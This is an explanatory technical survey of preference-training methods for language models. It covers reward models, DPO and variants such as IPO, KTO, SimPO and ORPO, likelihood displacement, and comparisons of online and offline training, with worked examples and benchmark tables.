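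Kreutzer and colleagues then tried to improve the general translation system, which had a BLEU score of 27.0 on TED talks. For the direct route, they used the students' average ratings as rewards for the 800 stored translations. For the reward-model route, they trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. The policy generated five new translations of each sentence, and a reward model scored them. They repeated the experiment with simulated verdicts, calculated by comparing each translation with a reference translation.

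| Training signal | BLEU with students' verdicts | BLEU with simulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ratings as rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| A new rating for every new translation | Not tested | 32.5 |

The students' ratings produced a gain of 0.5 points when used directly as rewards and 1.1 points when used to train a reward model. The direct gain was probably smaller because 800 translations were too few and the policy overfitted to them. Unreliable raters don't explain the difference, because simulated ratings with no human noise did no better when used directly. Training the reward model only on ratings from the eight most consistent raters didn't help either, and the score was again 28.1.

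### Why the reward model did better

The reward model predicted translation quality poorly. Its scores on new translations had a rank correlation of only about 0.22 with a standard automatic measure of quality. Training with the reward model still produced a better policy than training on the ratings alone, but it had two advantages that confound the comparison.

The first is extra data. Because 800 rated translations would not have been enough to train the reward model well, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of general text, which they scored automatically against reference translations. About 80% of the training batches came from these translations. Direct training used none of them, though the policy had already trained on text from the same source. They did not test a reward model trained on the automatic scores alone, so it is unknown how much of the extra 0.6 points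 came from the students' ratings. The better result for ratings than for comparisons does not settle this either, because simulated verdicts produced a similar gap.

The other advantage of a reward model is that the policy can explore by trying new translations and receiving a score for each. Training directly on the stored ratings can only make the 800 rated translations more or less likely, so it can't reward a better translation that nobody rated. The researchers limited exploration by sampling translations close to the policy's first choice, since the reward model might misjudge anything very different from its training data.

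Exploration is one of the main reasons to use a reward model, so it would be odd to discount the result because of it. But the experiment tested direct human reward only on stored outputs. The students never rated new translations during training, whereas direct training in a product like Cursor uses people's responses to new outputs. The closest comparison is the simulation in which every new translation got a new rating. It gained 5.5 points, five times as much as the best reward model trained on the students' judgements.

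That simulation makes direct training look better than it would be with human ratings. Its rewards came from a formula closely related to BLEU, so the policy was trained on something very like the final test, and no group of students could have supplied so many ratings. Even so, the result suggests that this reward model was a poor substitute for a good rating of every output. The reward model outperformed direct training because ratings were scarce, and with enough good ratings of new translations, direct training would probably have done better.

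Developers can also combine the two routes. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, describe an update that uses stored ratings to correct the reward model. If a person rated a stored translation 0.3 and the reward model predicts 0.5, the update gives that translation a correction of −0.2. It also samples new translations and rewards them with the reward model's predictions. In simulations, this method greatly narrowed the gap between training on stored ratings and training on fresh ones, even when the reward model was imperfect. With real people, however, the bias that a reward model might add and the noise it might remove were "yet to be quantified" in 2020.

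## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

Training through a reward model takes two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to aim for the same result in one. Its method, DPO, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with almost the same loss that developers use for a reward model.

### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

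best policy(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible response y to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Zeng and colleagues point out that calculating the best policy exactly requires a full list of the options. Such a list is impractical for text, so the formula can't produce the policy directly.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

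r(y) = β × log(best policy(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z

Z is still unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z cancels in the subtraction. Everything left is a probability that a language model can calculate. Substituting the policy in training for the best policy gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

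loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)) − log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected))])

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with an implicit reward, β log(policy/reference), in place of the learned score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this implicit reward can still represent every set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, and there is always a constant that makes the normalising term, log Z, zero. This equivalence holds for ideal solutions, but with a limited set of comparisons, DPO and training through a learned reward model can produce different policies.

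### A worked example

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference for the chosen response is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 1, the implicit rewards with β = 0.1 are 0.2 and −0.1. The margin is therefore 0.3, which gives a predicted preference of 57% and a loss of 0.55.

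The policy has changed far more than the predicted preference. It is now about seven times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a third as likely to produce the rejected one. The gap between the two log-ratios would have to grow from 3 to about 29 for the predicted preference to reach 95%.

The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β times the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong choice. That weight is now 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043, down from 0.05 at the start. As in training a reward model, comparisons that are already predicted well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because without it the model's text could degenerate.

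### What DPO saves and gives up

DPO saves the cost of training a separate reward model and of writing new responses during training.

The first tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, the models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for a policy trained through a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When people compared the two policies directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Another test trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier. PPO's shortfall in that case must have come from the reinforcement learning, since it was using the true reward.

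DPO learns only from responses that have been judged. In the summary test, the PPO policy also trained on extra Reddit posts that had no human comparisons, which DPO could not use. Developers can score new text with DPO's implicit reward, if it is accurate enough, or collect new judgements and run DPO on fresh outputs. The standard recipe also assumes that the reference model generated the stored responses. When another model had generated them, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

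### Near-certain preferences

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that certainty only as an infinite difference in score. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and it approaches its minimum only as the probability of B approaches zero, whatever the value of β. This is common because most datasets contain only one verdict on each pair, so the preference appears unanimous.

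Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their reasoning: a separately learned reward model restrains the policy in practice, and removing it can leave a policy that always gives the same response. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry score with a different reward, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference model. This can't exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains. The resulting loss is

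loss = (difference between the log-ratios − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target difference is 5. The worked example has a difference of 3, so its loss is 4 and training increases the difference. A difference of 7 also gives a loss of 4, but in that case training reduces the difference.

The target follows from the new reward. If A always beats B and the reference model writes each half the time, A beats a random draw 75% of the time (counting a tie with itself as half a win) and B 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by β = 0.1 gives a target of 5. This limits the final policy's preference for A to about 148 to 1. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid doing so.

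*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of a fixed target. IPO trains the policy to improve on the reference model by the same amount on every pair, however wrong the reference model was. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one, and the target improvement is 5. A policy that fits the target perfectly still gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 higher, so it is about 20 times more likely to write that response than the preferred one.

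A fixed target also treats a slight preference like a strong one. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) asked which of two preferences was stronger. Their version of DPO trains the model to give the stronger preference a larger margin than the weaker one currently has. Training took 1.24 times as long as with DPO. With one method of selecting pairs of preferences, the model predicted held-out choices about 8 percentage points better than the nearest alternative, but selecting pairs at random produced better responses. The labels came from language models' scores, so it is still unclear whether people can judge the strength of preferences reliably.

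### Thumbs-up data without pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for single responses labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO starts with the log-ratio r = log(policy/reference) for the judged response and compares it with a reference point z. For z it uses the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs. The loss is

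good response: weight × (1 − sigmoid(β × (r − z)))

bad response: weight × (1 − sigmoid(β × (z − r)))

Training makes good responses gain more probability than the policy's typical output does, and bad responses gain less. Developers can weight good and bad labels separately when one kind is much rarer.

The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so an example has little effect when the policy fits it either very well or very badly. This helps if the badly fitted examples are mislabelled, but hinders learning if they are correct but difficult. DPO instead gives the most weight to the comparisons that the policy fits worst.

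Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, trained KTO on these examples, and found that it matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This is surprising because splitting the pairs discards the record of which responses were compared. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Even a cruder method, which gave every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model.

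These results make ratings from live products look more usable. But even with 90% fewer good examples, the data had about one for every ten bad ones, and hearts on Meta's assistant were far rarer. KTO also can't correct for wrong labels, such as when a missing heart counts as a complaint.

### Dropping the reference model

DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, so the response with the higher reward isn't always the one the policy is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After the changes in the worked example, these become −58 and −51. The implicit reward now favours the chosen response, but the policy is still about 1,100 times more likely to write the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says DPO often produces this mismatch.

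*SimPO* (2024) removes the mismatch by dropping the reference model. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. Averaging is necessary because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. For example, a 100-token response with a total of −120 averages −1.2 per token, which is higher than the −1.5 average of a 20-token response with a total of −30.

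Dropping the reference model saves less memory than it seems to. *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO could use just as little if developers ran the reference model separately from training, although this isn't standard practice.

*SimPO* reported better results than existing methods across its training set-ups, but later comparisons are mixed. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared SimPO with DPO on three models using AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each response against one from GPT-4. After a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, SimPO had a higher win rate than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B (26.7% versus 21.7%) but a lower one on OLMo 7B (5.2% versus 9.0%).

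*ORPO* (2024) also does without a reference model, and combines preference training with the earlier stage of imitating good answers. Its loss has one term for imitating the chosen response and another that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If their average token probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, the odds are 1 and 1/3, so the chosen response has three times the odds of the rejected one. In the original tests, a reward model consistently scored ORPO's outputs above those from imitation alone and those from training through a reward model, and ORPO's lead over DPO grew with model size. These scores may differ from people's preferences.

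### A different account of what people judge

Methods that learn from clips of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, argue that people judge regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. For example, a robot might earn a reward only for reaching a goal. If it moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither, both clips have a total reward of zero. The usual assumption predicts that people would choose each clip equally often, although most people would prefer the first.

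Regret also simplifies the mathematics. Hejna and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning that gives the policy extra reward for varying its actions. In this setting, an action's shortfall relative to the best policy is proportional to the log-probability that the best policy gives it. A clip's score is therefore the sum of its actions' log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant, with later actions counting for slightly less. The loss is −log sigmoid of the preferred clip's score minus the other clip's score. It needs no reward model and, in its basic form, no reference model. Suppose the constant is 1 and there is no discount for later actions. If the policy gives each of three actions in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5, and each of three in the other clip 0.2, the difference in scores is 2.75 and the predicted probability of the preference is 94%.

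On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images as input, the method matched earlier techniques based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons for each clip, it beat them on five tasks out of six. The proof that it finds the best policy assumes unlimited comparisons, but with a finite number, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data.

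For single responses to the same prompt, using regret instead of reward makes no difference. The best achievable reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels out and leaves the difference in reward, as in DPO. The distinction matters for longer tasks, such as conversations or agentic tasks, where people may approve of a sensible step that hasn't yet produced a result.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

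DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In the worked example, the chosen response gained 2 and the rejected one lost 1, which gave a loss of 0.55. If the chosen response instead loses 4 and the rejected one loses 10, the difference is 6, the margin is 0.6, the predicted preference is 65% and the loss falls to 0.44. But the policy is now about 55 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response.

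In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability the judged responses lose goes to responses that nobody judged. In an example from Im and colleagues, a reference model gives response A a probability of 0.4 and responses B and C 0.3 each, and a person prefers B to A. If training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2, say, the policy has learned the preference, but it now writes C 70% of the time.

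The harm depends on what C is. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", which is harmless because the meaning is the same. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained most.

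The cause is how a language model scores words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives higher scores to words whose vectors better match its internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen word.

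A made-up example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely. Two numbers represent each word, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1), so "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Moving the model's internal state by that amount lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which reduces the loss, but it also makes the model more likely to say "Yes".

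For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states while it processes each response to score how similar the two responses in a comparison are. They trained models on sets of 512 comparisons with different levels of similarity. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the least similar sets. The number of characters or words that differ between the two responses, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict this loss.

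In a safety-training experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. After DPO, the share of prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although they were training it only to refuse. The model was already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then trained it to prefer one refusal to another very similar one, which moved probability away from refusals in general.

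DPO still works well in many applications, so displacement must often be harmless. Im and colleagues found a likely reason by measuring the changes token by token in Llama 3.1 8B. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but in many responses a single token's fell by about 10, making that token roughly 22,000 times less likely. One such drop makes the whole response very improbable, even if the policy would still write something almost identical.

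### Proposed repairs

If pairs of similar responses cause the problem, developers can remove them. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of comparisons with the least similar responses, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals declined again when they kept more. Filtering is effective for this dataset, but it discards most of the comparisons, which is wasteful if people supplied the judgements. Two papers try to use the difficult pairs instead. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) builds them into a training curriculum, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses them as evidence about which direction to update the model in, without applying DPO's loss to them.

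Other repairs change the loss. One approach from 2024 adds a term for imitating the chosen response. Another from the same year, DPO-Positive, has a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Im and colleagues instead penalise changes in the total probability of the pair, after adjusting for length. In their three-response example, the policy could move B from 0.3 to 0.5 and A from 0.4 to 0.2, which leaves C at 0.3. They tested all three repairs on Llama 3.1 8B:

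| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score, corrected for length | Average change on seven knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 0 |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 points |
| DPO with imitation | 4.1% | +0.5 points |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% | +1.4 points |
| DPO with the penalty on the pair's total | 25.0% | +3.0 points |

Imitation and DPO-Positive preserved the model's general abilities but made its responses worse than before training. Holding the total steady avoided this decline, perhaps because it lets the policy lower the probability of the rejected response and doesn't force it to raise the probability of a chosen response that may be mediocre. With SimPO, however, the same penalty slightly lowered this model's AlpacaEval score.

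Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fault to the KL penalty. If t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the response contributes t × log t to the penalty, weighted by its old probability. This is lowest when t is about 0.37, rather than 1, where the probability is unchanged. The contributions of all possible responses can't add up to less than zero, which is their total when no probability changes. But DPO's loss is equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the judged responses, and that penalty is lowest when those responses become less likely.

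SquaredPO instead uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1. In effect it divides β by t for each response, so the restraint doubles when a response's probability halves. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to summarise Reddit posts over four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

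SquaredPO's effect on quality was less impressive. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the untrained model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO the rate stayed at about 51%, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved the summaries.

*ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in vision-language models by putting most of the training pressure on the rejected response. In its test of ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of chosen responses rose early in training and then declined to about 2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25, so almost all of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely.

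*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to each comparison, which the reference model generates by always picking the most probable next token. A penalty lowers the probability of this response, but only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% on Llama 3 8B, and from 66.9% to 78.2% on Gemma 2 9B. However, Sun didn't measure displacement. Nobody judges the third response, so the penalty may fall on a good answer. The penalty also frees more probability without controlling which responses receive it.

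## Judging fresh outputs or stored ones

DPO differs from training through a reward model in two ways: it has no separate reward model, and it usually learns from stored outputs instead of fresh ones. If one method produces a better model, either difference could be the reason. But the two differences don't have to go together. DPO's loss works on any pair of responses with a verdict, including a pair the policy wrote a second ago, and a reward model can score old responses as easily as new ones. This gives four combinations:

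| | Stored outputs | Fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | Offline DPO | Online DPO with live judgements; direct human reward |
| Reward model | Offline reward-weighted training | Reinforcement learning on a reward model; online DPO with a reward model as judge |

In online DPO, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy before it writes the next pair. The judge could be a person, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that the policy's behaviour visibly changed only after about 256,000 samples. They considered people too expensive at that scale, so they prompted a large language model to judge each pair. In iterative DPO, the policy writes a whole dataset of responses, the judge labels it, and DPO trains the policy on it before the cycle repeats.

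In offline reward-weighted training, a reward model scores stored responses and the policy learns from the scores. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) describes one such method, UNA, as training the policy until its implicit reward for each response matches the score. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.3 should have a log-ratio of 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as under the reference model.

Most studies that compare DPO with reward models compare offline DPO with reinforcement learning. These methods differ both in whether they use a learned reward model and in whether they train on fresh or stored outputs, so the studies can show which method works better but not which difference explains the result.

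### How stored outputs go stale

Suppose a policy answers a question about resetting a router in four ways. It tells the user to look it up 60% of the time, gives a vague answer 38% of the time, gives the correct steps 1% of the time, and gives steps that include an invented one 1% of the time. If people compare random pairs of these answers, 46% of the pairs will contain a vague answer and one that tells the user to look it up. Only one pair in 5,000 will contain the correct steps and the steps with an invented one, so a dataset of 1,000 comparisons would probably include no such pair.

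Suppose training cuts the dismissive answers to 1%, and most of the lost probability goes to the detailed answers. The policy then gives vague answers 39% of the time, correct steps 30% and invented steps 30%. Invented steps are now its most serious fault, and 18% of fresh pairs would compare them with correct steps, but none of the stored comparisons do. Offline DPO keeps training against dismissive answers, even though they have almost disappeared. With β = 0.1, its weight on a comparison between a vague and a dismissive answer is still about 80% of what it was at the start.

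A reward model trained on the same 1,000 comparisons also lacks human judgements of invented steps. Guo and colleagues point out that such a model scores fresh outputs using old judgements.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*). A reward model that was not used in training gave the starting model's responses an average score of 0.532. DPO raised this to 0.611 and PPO to 0.718. Iterative DPO, in which a learned reward model labelled the policy's own responses, reached 0.678. Adding fresh outputs and a reward model to DPO therefore closed nearly two thirds of the gap with PPO, but we can't tell from this experiment how much each addition contributed.

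The differences were smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. It rated PPO's responses better than offline DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, and better than iterative DPO's in 36% and worse in 28%. The rest were ties. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, offline DPO and iterative DPO each won 55% of the time and PPO won 57%.

On a safety dataset, much of DPO's trouble came from a mismatch between the stored responses and the policy's own. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, the trained model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But PPO's policy was much more helpful, scoring 1.69 points above an existing model trained for the same task, while iterative DPO's policy scored 2.96 points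 below that model.

Programming problems allow DPO and PPO to be compared without a reward model, because tests show whether a program works. Before training with either method, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts. Iterative DPO lowered this to 34.2%, and PPO raised it to 44.4%. A reward model can't explain the difference, but the use of fresh programs might. The DPO pairs came from the starting model, supplemented with dataset solutions for problems it hadn't solved, while PPO trained on new programs throughout.

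PPO's advantage also depended on careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the improvements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO cut the share of introductory problems solved to 18.0%. A comparison based only on that setup would have favoured DPO.

In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used each method to train Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the same five datasets of labelled comparisons, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO was ahead on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5).

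The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains judgements from GPT-4 rather than people, with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would widen PPO's lead. They first used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model. A reward model with 70 billion parameters improved the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for one with 13 billion. But when they used PPO to train policies on these reward models, the larger one raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from school-level maths problems, where accuracy went from 53% to 58%.

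PPO can also use prompts that have no human verdicts, but adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix didn't raise the overall average. Extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. With prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set and the larger reward model, accuracy rose from 46% before training to 62% after it.

### The same pairs in a different order

In May 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of fresh outputs by itself in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss throughout, so the results don't reflect a difference between DPO's loss and PPO's. An 11-billion-parameter model, acting as a simulated judge, labelled the comparisons in four public datasets. In the offline version, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these comparisons. In the online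 version, a preference model of the same size learned from them, then chose between pairs of responses the policy had just written.

For the same divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better. Their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version. So far, the experiment had changed two things at once, because only the online version had a preference model.

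The researchers then saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, along with the preference model's verdicts. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order would repeat the online run exactly, so they shuffled them. The new policy trained on the same responses and verdicts, but the responses no longer matched what it was generating at the time. On most of the datasets, it did little better than a policy trained on the original stored comparisons. On a set of chatbot conversations, however, it came close to the online result.

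Both runs used the same reward signal, so this is strong evidence that timing matters. But the outputs don't have to be perfectly fresh. Performance held steady when the researchers shuffled the pairs slightly and fell only with heavier shuffling. A developer could therefore probably collect judgements in batches, as in iterative DPO, without losing much performance.

Using better stored responses did not make up for the lack of fresh ones. In another test, the finished online policy wrote both responses in each pair, and the simulated judge labelled them. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly, even though the responses were far better than its own. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

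The result does not hold in every setting. When the researchers trained the policy to imitate the winning response instead of using IPO, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the fresh ones. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, also lost less from shuffling on two of the three tasks. Human judgements might give different results too, since a single model supplied all the preferences treated as true. One proposed explanation for the result, from *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), is that stored data are poor at keeping the policy close to its reference model.

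### When the judge changes too

Guo and colleagues reported the most striking results in favour of fresh outputs. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models, to summarise Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the online DPO policy's summaries 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But the two policies differed in who judged their training outputs as well as in whether those outputs were fresh, because humans had judged the stored pairs and the much larger PaLM 2-L judged the fresh ones.

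The online policy did worse when its judge was smaller. In comparisons scored by Google's Gemini Pro, it beat the offline policy 82% of the time when trained with PaLM 2-L as its judge, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which was the same size as the policy. With PaLM 2-XS, training on poor judgements of fresh outputs worked less well than training on human judgements of stored ones.

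*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar result. A small model learned from human comparisons to judge outputs, then labelled pairs for training Qwen2.5-3B with a variant of DPO. Qwen2.5-3B did consistently better when trained on stored pairs than on fresh ones. Only the stored pairs resembled those the judge had learned from.

Guo and colleagues also compared the two entries in the fresh column of the table: online DPO with PaLM 2-L judging every pair, and online DPO with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's verdicts. The version with the reward model won less than 30% of the time. This suggests that a reward model can be worse than the judge it was trained to imitate when both judge fresh outputs.

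### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with tighter controls. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss and the same settings in both versions. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same human comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the training pair.

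GPT-4o preferred the online policies to the offline ones, even when both trained for the same number of steps. A further round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements. This is surprising because the reward model had learned only from comparisons that the policy had already trained on.

To see whether the variety of the human data explained this, the researchers built a narrower dataset, in which the starting model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO from the starting model now did only about as well as offline DPO. This makes sense, because the reward model was in effect relabelling much the same summaries as before. Online DPO still brought an improvement when it began from the policy that offline DPO had produced. In this experiment, at least, the reward model helped only once the policy was writing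 summaries that differed from the starting model's.

Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set for online DPO by adding prompts of the same kind that had no human judgements, but the results barely improved.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, tested newer models on UltraFeedback. Their online methods used a reward model trained on the same dataset, so they had no extra source of judgements. The figures below are win rates against stronger models, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2:

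| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.1% | 48.5% |
| Offline DPO | 25.2% | 28.9% | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| Offline SimPO | 38.2% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 54.6% |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| PPO | 40.5% | 40.8% | 44.3% | 55.1% |

Online DPO was close to PPO throughout, and slightly ahead in one column. Once DPO had fresh outputs and a reward model, reinforcement learning added little. At least for chat, this weakens the 2024 finding that PPO keeps a clear lead over iterative DPO.

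However, the SimPO row complicates the case for fresh outputs. SimPO used only stored comparisons and no reward model, yet on Llama it closed most of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, and on Qwen it beat online DPO on Arena-Hard. Some of offline DPO's shortfall must therefore come from its loss function rather than from its use of stored outputs.

Wang's results also show how much the loss can matter. GIFT and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, both score groups of fresh responses with a reward model. GRPO makes a response more likely if its score is above the group's average. GIFT puts the scores and the policy's implicit rewards on a common scale, then trains the policy to make them match. With the same reward model, GIFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate to 48.8%, against 35.3% for GRPO. That gap is about as large as the one between offline and online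 DPO on Llama. However, GIFT's responses were nearly twice as long as GRPO's, and the correction may not remove all of the advantage of longer responses. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the two methods scored almost the same at this model size (3.0% and 3.2%).

### Mixed pipelines

Online DPO with a reward model is a compromise between the two main routes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual steps. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the chosen and rejected pair. The DPO loss trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy generates the next set of responses.

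Pairing the best response with the worst gives a more reliable label, because the reward model is less likely to have ranked them in the wrong order. Suppose four responses score 1.9, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. According to the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the top response to the bottom one 90% of the time, but to the second-best only 67% of the time. With this pairing, however, the policy isn't trained to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones, and two of the four responses go unused.

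The mixed method is simpler than PPO because it doesn't need a value model, an extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. It is also faster. Yang and colleagues' timings imply that online DPO took about 42% as long as PPO. It is still much slower than offline DPO.

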